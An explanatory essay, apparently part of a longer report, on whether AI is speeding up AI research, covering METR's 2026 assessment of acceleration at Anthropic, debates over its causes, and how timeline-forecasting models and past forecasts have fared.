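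The value of small trials depends on how well their results carry over to large models. Suppose a company can afford either eight full-scale trials or 1,000 small ones, and that the effects of random changes follow a normal distribution at both scales. The best of the eight full-scale trials is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. The best of the 1,000 small trials is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean at small scale, but its expected advantage at full scale is 3.24 × r, where r is the correlation between small-scale and full-scale effects. The small trials are therefore the better choice when r is above 0.44. If r is 0.9, their expected gain is 2.9 standard deviations, about twice that of the full-scale trials.

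So blind search is too expensive on full-scale models but affordable on small ones. Cost also limits directed search, because researchers who can't afford to repeat a large experiment may mistake luck for success, as the agents did.

Nobody has measured r for frontier training as a whole, and it probably varies widely between kinds of change. Muon, a training method first developed for the speedrun, is now widely used. The agents' adjustments seem less likely to be useful for other models, and the speedrun's maintainer thought so too. Small trials can also miss important improvements. The better rule for dividing a training budget had little advantage at small scale, and the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with compute. A company that chose changes blindly on small models would tend to collect minor adjustments and overlook improvements like these, unless someone had a reason to pay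 for a larger test.

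## Evidence from inside one developer on why progress sped up

Outsiders can't see how many of a company's training runs failed, how much compute each one used, or who thought of the changes that worked. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic let METR study many of its internal records to find out whether its models were improving faster than before and whether AI was the reason. The inquiry started from a trend line that had become steeper.

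### Comparing two slopes

The AECI is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which adds internal benchmarks and unreleased models. Anthropic uses it for a slope-ratio test. The company takes the models that set a new company record, fits one line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, and compares them:

slope ratio = recent points per year / earlier points per year

A ratio of 1 means the pace hasn't changed, and a ratio of 2 means one year now brings as many points as two years used to.

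In Anthropic's figures from April 2026, for example, a line through eight record-setting models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6, rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, or roughly five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, released the same month, was only about 1.0 point above the line, within the normal error. It scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it set no record and didn't count towards the ratio.

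The ratio depends heavily on where the second line begins. When Anthropic placed the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. When it placed the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. The second calculation mostly reflects the two-month gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so a single impressive model determines the ratio.

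Anthropic attributed the jump to human research. In the system card, the technical document released with Mythos Preview, the company said AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd listed other possible causes. The score might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have caught up after lagging on the ECI. It might also have trained a much larger model than before, since Mythos cost users about five times as much. A larger training run brings future gains forward, but a company can't keep increasing its compute that quickly.

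Opus 4.7's score fits the larger-run explanation best. Faster research across the company should have raised both models, whereas extra size would have raised only the bigger one. This is suggestive at most, because a company may not use its newest methods in every model, and faster research takes time to reach finished products. Anthropic's explanation could also be right, if its researchers had to solve new problems to make the larger run work.

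### Eleven weeks of access

By autumn there were more models to compare. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a study that ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and saw scores for unreleased models, training compute by area, past efficiency gains, staff numbers, amounts of code and spending on AI agents. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and took no payment from Anthropic.

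METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

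The ratio measures a change of pace but doesn't identify its cause. To find the cause, METR needed information that isn't in the charts. It used Anthropic's compute records to rule out the most obvious explanation, that training compute had started growing faster. A hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). That left Anthropic's heavy use of AI in its own research as the main candidate.

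METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so the 80% applies to the end of the period, not the whole year.

Ruling out compute as the cause of the speed-up doesn't establish that AI was responsible, and the public evidence that it was is fairly thin. The speed-up began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, and researchers told METR that AI had sped up their work a lot. The timing would be stronger evidence if nothing else had changed at Anthropic in late 2025.

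### A jump or a steeper line

A one-off jump can look like faster progress in a slope-ratio test. Suppose scores normally rise by 14 points a year, but one unusually large model adds a one-time gain of six points. Scores rise by 20 points that year, about 1.4 times the usual amount, and by 14 again the next. Someone who stopped measuring after the year of the jump could wrongly conclude that research had sped up.

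80,000 Hours reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this objection to METR's figure. Ord thinks Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and that after allowing for the jump, the remaining progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. METR's finding about compute doesn't quite answer this, because a company's compute can grow steadily over several years while the amount used to train its models rises in one large step, when the company trains a bigger one.

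The models that came after the jump are better evidence, because their scores would rise at the old rate if there had only been a jump. Zvi accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos, with the same pace before and after, but thinks the internal models rule this out. METR had scores for three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which completed training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7 times, and adding the newest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9.

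dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. dprkay also noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as two public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. If each pair shares the same underlying model, as dprkay suspects, the internal scores add less independent evidence than their number suggests.

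So the scores count against a jump with no lasting change, but they can't separate a large jump with a modest change in slope from a small jump with a large change in slope. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, but the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted.

### Was Anthropic catching up?

The ratio also rises if the earlier period was slow. A company that gained 10 points a year while its rivals gained 15, then sped up to 20 a year, has doubled its own pace but is only a third faster than its rivals were. Bot Mutiny reports that the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR said the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

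nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts on LessWrong that began in 2024, has a more specific version of the objection. The rise in the industry's pace in 2024, which Epoch AI linked to reasoning models, came mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic's models show no speed-up at that point. Their own break came in late 2025 and looks much the same, with a slope that suddenly doubles and then stays roughly constant. Anthropic may simply have learned to train reasoning models on a large scale about a year after OpenAI did.

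This is a serious alternative to METR's explanation because it predicts the same speed-up at the same time. It also explains why each company seems to have sped up only once. If coding agents were the main cause, we might have expected OpenAI's progress to speed up a second time when its own agents became good, unless Anthropic's agents were better or Anthropic's staff used them more.

If better reasoning training caused the speed-up, Anthropic's line should stay straight at its new, steeper slope, whereas if the cause was AI that keeps improving at research, the line should keep getting steeper. METR saw hints that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, which favours the AI research explanation, but one year and a handful of models are too little to measure a further change in a slope that changed so recently.

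METR had separate data on reinforcement learning, so it could look inside Anthropic for signs of delayed reasoning training. It still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Its detailed reasons are redacted, so outsiders can't tell how well it answered this objection. Public data allow a partial check of the broader suspicion that Anthropic was only catching up. According to 80,000 Hours, the economist Tadepalli ran such a check expecting it to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced of it.

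### Easily checked tasks

The AECI mostly measures tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend beyond such tasks to messier work.

METR also thinks the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. Scores on mathematics tests, for example, didn't start rising much faster when AI began to solve famous open problems. This is a reason to suspect that the index could understate progress as well as overstate it, but it doesn't show that AI's progress on management or nursing tasks sped up along with its progress on programming.

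The limitation matters more for the size of the speed-up than for the question of cause. AI research involves a lot of programming and many experiments with measurable results, so gains confined to checkable work could still make Anthropic's research faster, even if they did little for most other occupations.

### From lines of code to research

In July 2026, before METR's study began, Kwa tried to estimate AI's effect on Anthropic's researchers from one public number, the eightfold rise in daily code per engineer reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Kwa asked how much more research eight times as much code would produce if AI helped with nothing else.

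The simplest model treats research as a product of code and other work, such as thinking, writing and discussion:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa set it at one half. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

That formula assumes that researchers still spend half their time on code, but they may not. If extra code is little use without extra thought, they will finish coding quickly and spend more of their time on other work. If code can replace other work, they will do more coding. For each case, Kwa calculated how much AI must have sped up coding for total code to rise exactly eightfold.

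| How well code replaces other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| Moderately | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| Well | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

The answers in the last column are almost equal because two effects cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, the coding speed-up must have been very large, which frees a lot of time for everything else, whereas if code is a good substitute, a smaller speed-up is enough because researchers have moved into coding. The effects cancel almost exactly at an increase of e², or 7.4 times, which happens to be close to eight.

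The result is much more sensitive to the other assumption. If researchers had spent a third of their time coding instead of half, the simple formula would give a gain of exactly two. AI probably also speeds up routine code more than the code that matters most, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In a METR experiment from early 2025, ten programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. With a correction of 1.83 for this, Kwa's range falls to about 1.8 to 2.1.

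Some of the extra code may also have little value. Kwa mentions colleagues at METR who generate project diagrams and web interfaces they would never have written by hand. Kwa's central estimate was a gain of about 2.5, and others at METR disagreed with the reasoning.

If a company's researchers get 2.5 times as much done, its models improve less than 2.5 times as fast, because experiments also need chips. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of research depends on researchers' output raised to the power 0.55, so 2.5 times the output makes research about 1.7 times as fast. If better methods supply half of all progress and compute supplies the other half at an unchanged rate, total progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast as before (0.5 + 0.5 × 1.7).

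On this rough calculation, the code figures look compatible with AI having a real effect on progress in the spring of 2026, but not with it having doubled the overall pace by then. The effect could have grown by October, because code output was still rising quickly, from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and then eight times, and AI may also have been helping with work besides code.

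### What staff say about their own speed

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In March 2026, the median respondent to a company survey said AI had multiplied output by four. In informal Slack polls, employees put the multiple at about 12 in October for the newest internal model, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and one person's gain isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. An employee who finishes the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the results. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

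People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. The programmers in METR's early-2025 experiment thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. They used older models, and some had little practice with them, so the error may be smaller now, but nobody has measured how much smaller.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain as one where Anthropic would be just as happy if AI assistance vanished and each technical employee instead did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as programming. According to the post, a gain that large is very unlikely. An employee answering a quick poll may have meant something much narrower, such as how long the day's coding would have taken by hand.

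Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the number by working backward from overall progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. If AI doubled overall progress without faster growth in compute, better methods must be arriving two to three times as fast as before. If experiments and labour matter equally for finding those methods, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. New ideas also become harder to find, so sustaining the pace for months takes even more labour. Cotra guesses that the total increase in labour is about tenfold.

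The tenfold figure is close to the 12 times that employees report. Cotra finds the match surprising, but it doesn't make the polls reliable. The figure is how much AI would have to contribute if METR's conclusion is right, so a reader who doubts that conclusion has no reason to expect it. The calculation is perhaps more useful as a test of METR's claim, because it shows how large a change in daily work the claim requires. The gap between Kwa's 2.5 in the spring and ten in October is large, even allowing for better models and help with tasks other than code.

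### Taking METR's word for it

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR admits that the public must therefore rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material.

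Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster and increase the danger. McCandlish also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

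The defence is reasonable, but it means outsiders must rely on METR's account instead of the data. That account deserves some weight because METR's staff had thought a large acceleration unlikely, since new ideas get harder to find and progress depends on compute, and most of those on the project changed their minds after seeing the records. But they still disagreed with one another, and METR says much of the undisclosed evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same files might have attributed a different percentage to AI.

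Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. As Cotra describes it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. In a public report in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that it had already passed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

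In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. 80,000 Hours reports that a later filing for Anthropic's sale of shares said the company had now crossed its threshold. Anthropic has access to everything METR saw, so its agreement is useful evidence about the pace of progress. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the policy only requires that AI be a plausible cause.

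### More ideas or better ones

If METR is right about both the pace and the cause, AI could have sped up Anthropic's research by helping researchers choose better what to try, or by making each attempt so easy that the choice matters less. One researcher quoted by 80,000 Hours seems to describe the second, saying that promising directions had turned up because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

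Testing all ten ideas relies less on judging them beforehand and more on selecting from the results, though it isn't blind search, since a person thought of the ideas and had some reason for each. If a team used to test one idea a week with a one-in-ten chance of success, it found a useful change about every ten weeks. Testing ten ideas a week, it finds about one every week, even if its judgement hasn't improved. If easier trials made it less careful and the chance of success fell to one in 30, it would still find one about every three weeks.

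Most of the other evidence also suggests that AI has so far contributed more labour than insight. In April, Anthropic said the gains from Mythos Preview were in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". In the autumn, its staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant. The balance may be shifting. Early in 2026, Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, but by August it was doing about a quarter, under human supervision. Those figures count completed work, though. Comparing how many ideas failed for each one Anthropic adopted, before and after October 2025, would show more directly whether the search for ideas had improved.

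## What forecasting models assume and how forecasts have fared

Forecasters who use this evidence to predict a date have to decide how many of the causes to include in their models. The simplest models include none, while more elaborate ones add compute, research staff and AI's contribution to its own development. Each addition gives forecasters more numbers to estimate or guess.

### A straight line

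Extending a straight line takes two numbers, today's time horizon and its doubling time:

horizon after t months = horizon today × 2^(t/T)

Here T is the doubling time in months, and the date is the only variable that drives growth. With a horizon of 40 hours today and a doubling every four months, AI would reach a horizon of 167 hours, or one working month, in about eight months.

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's results, found that a straight line, two accelerating curves and an S-curve with a ceiling all fitted the data about equally well. The straight line reached a one-month horizon in September 2028, and the faster of the two accelerating curves reached it ten months earlier, in November 2027. For a horizon of 125 years, the dates were July 2032 and December 2029. The S-curve almost never reached even a month. A METR researcher objected that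 the alternatives to the straight line would probably fit worse with data going back to 2019, but when the analyst added the older AI models, the fits were still too close to show which curve was best.

### A doubling time that shrinks

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents in the scenario become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, and superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, arrives by early 2028. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, knowing that every added detail makes a story less likely to come true.

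A separate timelines model estimated when AI would become a superhuman coder. One version extended METR's time horizon, with an option for superexponential growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes T months, the whole endless series takes

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10 × T

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after ten times the current doubling time. At four months per doubling, that is 40 months away.

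Past growth does little to rule out shrinking doubling times, as an invented example shows. Suppose the horizon has grown from 37.5 minutes to 40 hours in two years, which is six doublings. One forecaster thinks each doubling took four months. Another thinks the first took 5.1 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before.

| Date | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
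|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 37.5 minutes | 37.5 minutes |
| One year ago | 5 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Today | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| In one year | 2 working months | 11 working months |
| In two years | 15 working months | 25,000 working years |
| In three years | 10 working years | Infinite since month 27 |

The two histories never differ by much more than a factor of 1.4, which is small compared with METR's error margins for strong models. If each doubling had taken 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10% less, the history would look even more like a straight line, and the horizon would become infinite after five and a half years.

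The blogger titotal criticized this part of the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The date when the horizon becomes infinite depends on the doubling time and how fast it shrinks, but not on the starting horizon. In the model, a far weaker AI would therefore become a superhuman coder at almost the same time, which is hard to believe. The blogger also argued that the model reproduced METR's past results poorly and that several other curves fitted the same few points.

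Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but they defended superexponential growth on the grounds that the horizon must become infinite once AI can do everything people can. This is a good argument that growth will eventually accelerate, but not that it will accelerate by 10% per doubling, starting now. The forecast depends on both the rate and the start date.

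### Research that speeds itself up

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, replaces the date with causes. It has eight parameters and two equations. In the first, S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

rate of change of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

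In the model, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do. When AI can do half of them, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and at 99% it gets 100 times as many. The exponent on labour, α, is small because extra researchers soon run short of compute for experiments. If α is 0.2, a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up research only 2.5-fold. ζ is the corresponding exponent for compute, and β sets how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

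The second equation links capability to automation:

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly the share rises after that. Together the equations form a loop in which better software lets AI do more of the research, which makes the software improve faster.

Kwa set the starting values by educated guesswork and by asking colleagues. Kwa assumed that AI could do between a quarter and a half of the tasks in January 2026 and that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. In the model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. In the median simulation, AI can do 99% of AI research in 2032.

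The model's results depend heavily on the parameter v, which nobody has measured well. Going from half of the tasks to 99% takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute at the fast end of Kwa's range and about 240 million times as much at the slow end. If effective compute kept growing at its initial rate of 13-fold a year, that would take 2.7 years at the fast end and 7.5 years at the slow end. Kwa wanted to test the model on earlier years, but AI did so little research before 2025 that the most important effect would hardly appear.

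### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced its 2025 model with one that has 33 parameters. The new model treats coding separately from research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Its main early milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The original version used the time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, so it kept the old difficulty with shrinking doubling times. METR points out that changing the one parameter that controls the shrinkage could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049.

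The December 2025 version forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model did. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of the delay to a lower estimate of how far AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. Three months later, the forecast dates moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had cut their estimates of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5.

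By August the group preferred a different starting point, coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes a version with only three parameters:

uplift after t months = 1 + (uplift today − 1) × 2^(t/T)

Kokotajlo put today's uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time of the part above 1 at five months. Growing that part from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. If today's uplift were only 1.04, the lowest figure Kokotajlo considered reasonable, the same calculation would give spring 2030. This method is less sensitive to its inputs than one based on a superexponential time horizon, but uplift is harder to measure, and much of the evidence for it comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff.

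Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on uplift, time horizon and company revenue all gave nearly the same date. But the same person had guessed the parameters for all three, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The group concedes in its update that it may have leaned unconsciously towards its existing views.

METR's November study of Anthropic then changed the forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpreted it as showing that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. They reran the model and kept only the simulated futures with that much acceleration by November 2026. In half of those, a superhuman AI researcher arrives by February 2027. A company reaches that milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to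 mid-2028.

Keeping only the futures that match the evidence is a sound way to learn from it, if the evidence is right. But even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, fewer than 4% of the futures had a speed-up that large, so the new date depends on the unusual parameter values those few shared. That date moved later when the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. The group suspected that something was wrong with the model as well as its settings, but could not yet tell what.

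### From a past rise to a date

All these forecasts, including the straight line, depend on the scale keeping its meaning. In early 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. Cotra raised a deeper problem in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), which is that hardly any software project is a year-long task in the way that fixing one bug is a one-hour task. Most large projects are bundles of jobs that take a few weeks each, so an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might handle far larger projects by dividing them among copies of itself. Its measured horizon would then rise sharply with little change in ability. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project well might take two months.

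The inputs also have to keep growing, or something has to replace them. Extending a straight line assumes this implicitly, while a causal model needs an explicit schedule for compute and staff, which readers can change. In the slowdown model, for example, a one-month horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.

Even with steady inputs, a forecaster needs to know whether the same effort will keep bringing the same gains. In Kwa's model, raising β to 0.9 delays 99% automation to about 2034. This question matters much more for forecasts that go beyond full automation. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the date at which AI takes over AI research from what happens afterwards. Evidence that this date is close doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating after it. That would require each gain in capability to add enough AI labour to make the next gain come sooner, even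 with a fixed supply of chips.

Noise in recent results can look like a change in slope. The AI Futures Project cut its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to about four, partly because of three newly tested models. That moved the predicted date for a capability ten doublings away 15 months earlier. METR's later figure of 110 days suggests the cut was justified, but if the three models had scored well only by chance, the same cut would have moved the date earlier by mistake.

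A forecast's target must also correspond to something real. Naam found that the task lengths in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times those that models could handle reliably inside OpenAI. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the gap at only a factor of two or three for ordinary work inside AI companies. But for software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, it puts the horizon at about 20 times METR's figure. Models could therefore reach a "one-month horizon" years earlier on some kinds of work than on others.

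Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a similar objection to the November forecasts. The AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028, but METR's evidence concerned only AI research. People who expect slow progress often argue that other fields will lack the data AI needs to learn them, so an acceleration at Anthropic gives them little reason to change their minds.

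### From a past rise to a cause

A forecaster can make all of these assumptions and still have no view on what caused the rise. To infer a cause, we also need to compare it with another possible cause that would have produced a different curve.

AI's contribution to research has to be separated from the progress people would have made without it. The AI Futures Model can simulate that "human-only" path. In August the group behind the model stopped treating this path as a good approximation of the present pace, because AI had begun to help noticeably. The difference between the simulated paths with and without AI's help measures AI's effect only if everything else in the model is right.

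Tadepalli thinks faster growth in compute for experiments may explain part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause at Anthropic, but not faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In the formula that Tadepalli borrows from Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth of experimental compute would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. The curve would bend upwards in much the same way, but AI would have caused less of the acceleration. Naam mentions a similar finding by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

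Tadepalli also tested whether the necessary gain in labour was believable. If AI made each Anthropic researcher seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers about trades of this kind, and the median answer implied that AI made them about 1.3 times as fast, which would raise the overall pace by only 10–12%. Tadepalli thinks the true effect is only a little larger. OpenAI's staff may get less from AI than Anthropic's, and hypothetical trades are difficult to judge, so the survey gives a reason to doubt the sevenfold gain but doesn't refute it.

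We can learn even less from these models about whether researchers search with foresight. In Kwa's equations, research output depends on labour and compute. A laboratory that chose its experiments brilliantly and one that tried everything would differ only in parameter values, and either could produce the same curve. The AI Futures Model does include foresight, as research taste. Lifland, for instance, raised the estimated advantage of a top researcher's taste over a typical researcher's from 3.7-fold to fourfold. But that number was a judgement put into the model, so the model's output can't count as evidence that foresight drove progress.

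### Forecasts with a known result

Cotra published a forecast on 14 January 2026 that became one of the clearest tests. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours, and METR's long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent progress had looked faster, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks and scored about 12 hours. Cotra then judged the forecast much too low and guessed that the time horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

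By November the best models could do tasks that take about a working week. That is around the top of Cotra's original range and less than half of her revised guess, although METR had changed its tasks by then. Two weeks after the forecast, METR published its doubling time of 131 days. Extrapolating at that rate from Claude Opus 4.5 gives about 41 hours at the end of December, and the two ends of METR's interval give 28 and 66 hours. This simple extrapolation was more accurate than either of Cotra's judgements.

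*AI 2027* has a longer record, but it is harder to score. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that its predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, about a month late. These were the easiest predictions to verify. The AI Futures Project, grading its own scenario, estimated that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace in early 2026 and at 70–90% in August. At 75%, something that takes 24 months in the scenario would take 32.

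These percentages average very different measures. The blog Second Thoughts objected that AI's actual uplift to research was only 17% of the predicted level, and that the overall grade came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The group replied that company revenue had since risen above the prediction. In August it explained that it had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began, which made later progress look worse. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues judged AI-driven acceleration to be five months ahead of the scenario. Part of this swing must come from the difficulty of measuring uplift.

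Some of the wrong predictions had nothing to do with the speed of AI progress. In the scenario, China had brought its AI projects together under central control by mid-2026, but the group found little sign of this. The scenario also had the leading American company secured against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, but the group judged that the companies hadn't achieved this.

Kokotajlo's earlier essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, predicted the next five years of AI in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Astral Codex Ten judged nearly all of its predictions for the period up to early 2025 correct. The exceptions included American limits on chip exports and AI's first victory over people at the board game Diplomacy, which were predicted for 2024 and 2025 but both happened in 2022, and a wave of AI propaganda that never came. The blog's author had helped to write *AI 2027*, so this is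 a friendly assessment. The essay is also a single success, noticed among the many forecasts that people made in 2021.

In the newest results, forecasts were mostly too low. The clearest example is the August model, which gave a probability of under 4% to the acceleration that METR reported. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Redwood Research records a related forecast that models' horizons on easily checked tasks would be about four times METR's figure. They turned out to be about 20 times that figure.

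The size of the August miss depends on METR's estimate, though. METR wouldn't have been surprised if Anthropic's overall speed-up were only 1.3-fold. If AI caused 80% of that gain, its contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.24-fold, close to what Greenblatt expected. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says of the speed-up that "it’s hard to say exactly how much".

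### A survey that has not yet resolved

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on general questions) about a sudden threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute. The question, given in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts gave this a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%.

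Both groups also answered assuming that AI had outperformed people at month-long, open-ended research projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. Neither group thought it would mean much if AI beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, because many of them already expected that by 2027. With so few participants, one or two different answers could have shifted either median. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science.

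METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace may be more relevant to the question than the word "doubled" suggests, though it doesn't settle it. The survey's baseline is the slower period before 2024. Suppose capability indexes rise with the logarithm of effective compute, and the ECI's early pace of about eight points a year applies to the whole six years. A threefold acceleration would then require 24 points a year for two years. dprkay reads METR's chart as showing Anthropic's index rising by about 29 points a year.

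This comparison is rough because it uses one company's index, whose units may differ from Epoch AI's, and extends the early pace to years before most of the ECI's tests existed. The acceleration would also have to last two years. Still, 8% now looks low, if anything.

A more dramatic forecast, Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, will resolve sooner. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%, using a stricter definition than Anthropic's. Forecasts this specific are rare. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show how reliable its methods are, and almost no independent checks on its most influential models.

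### How far to trust the line

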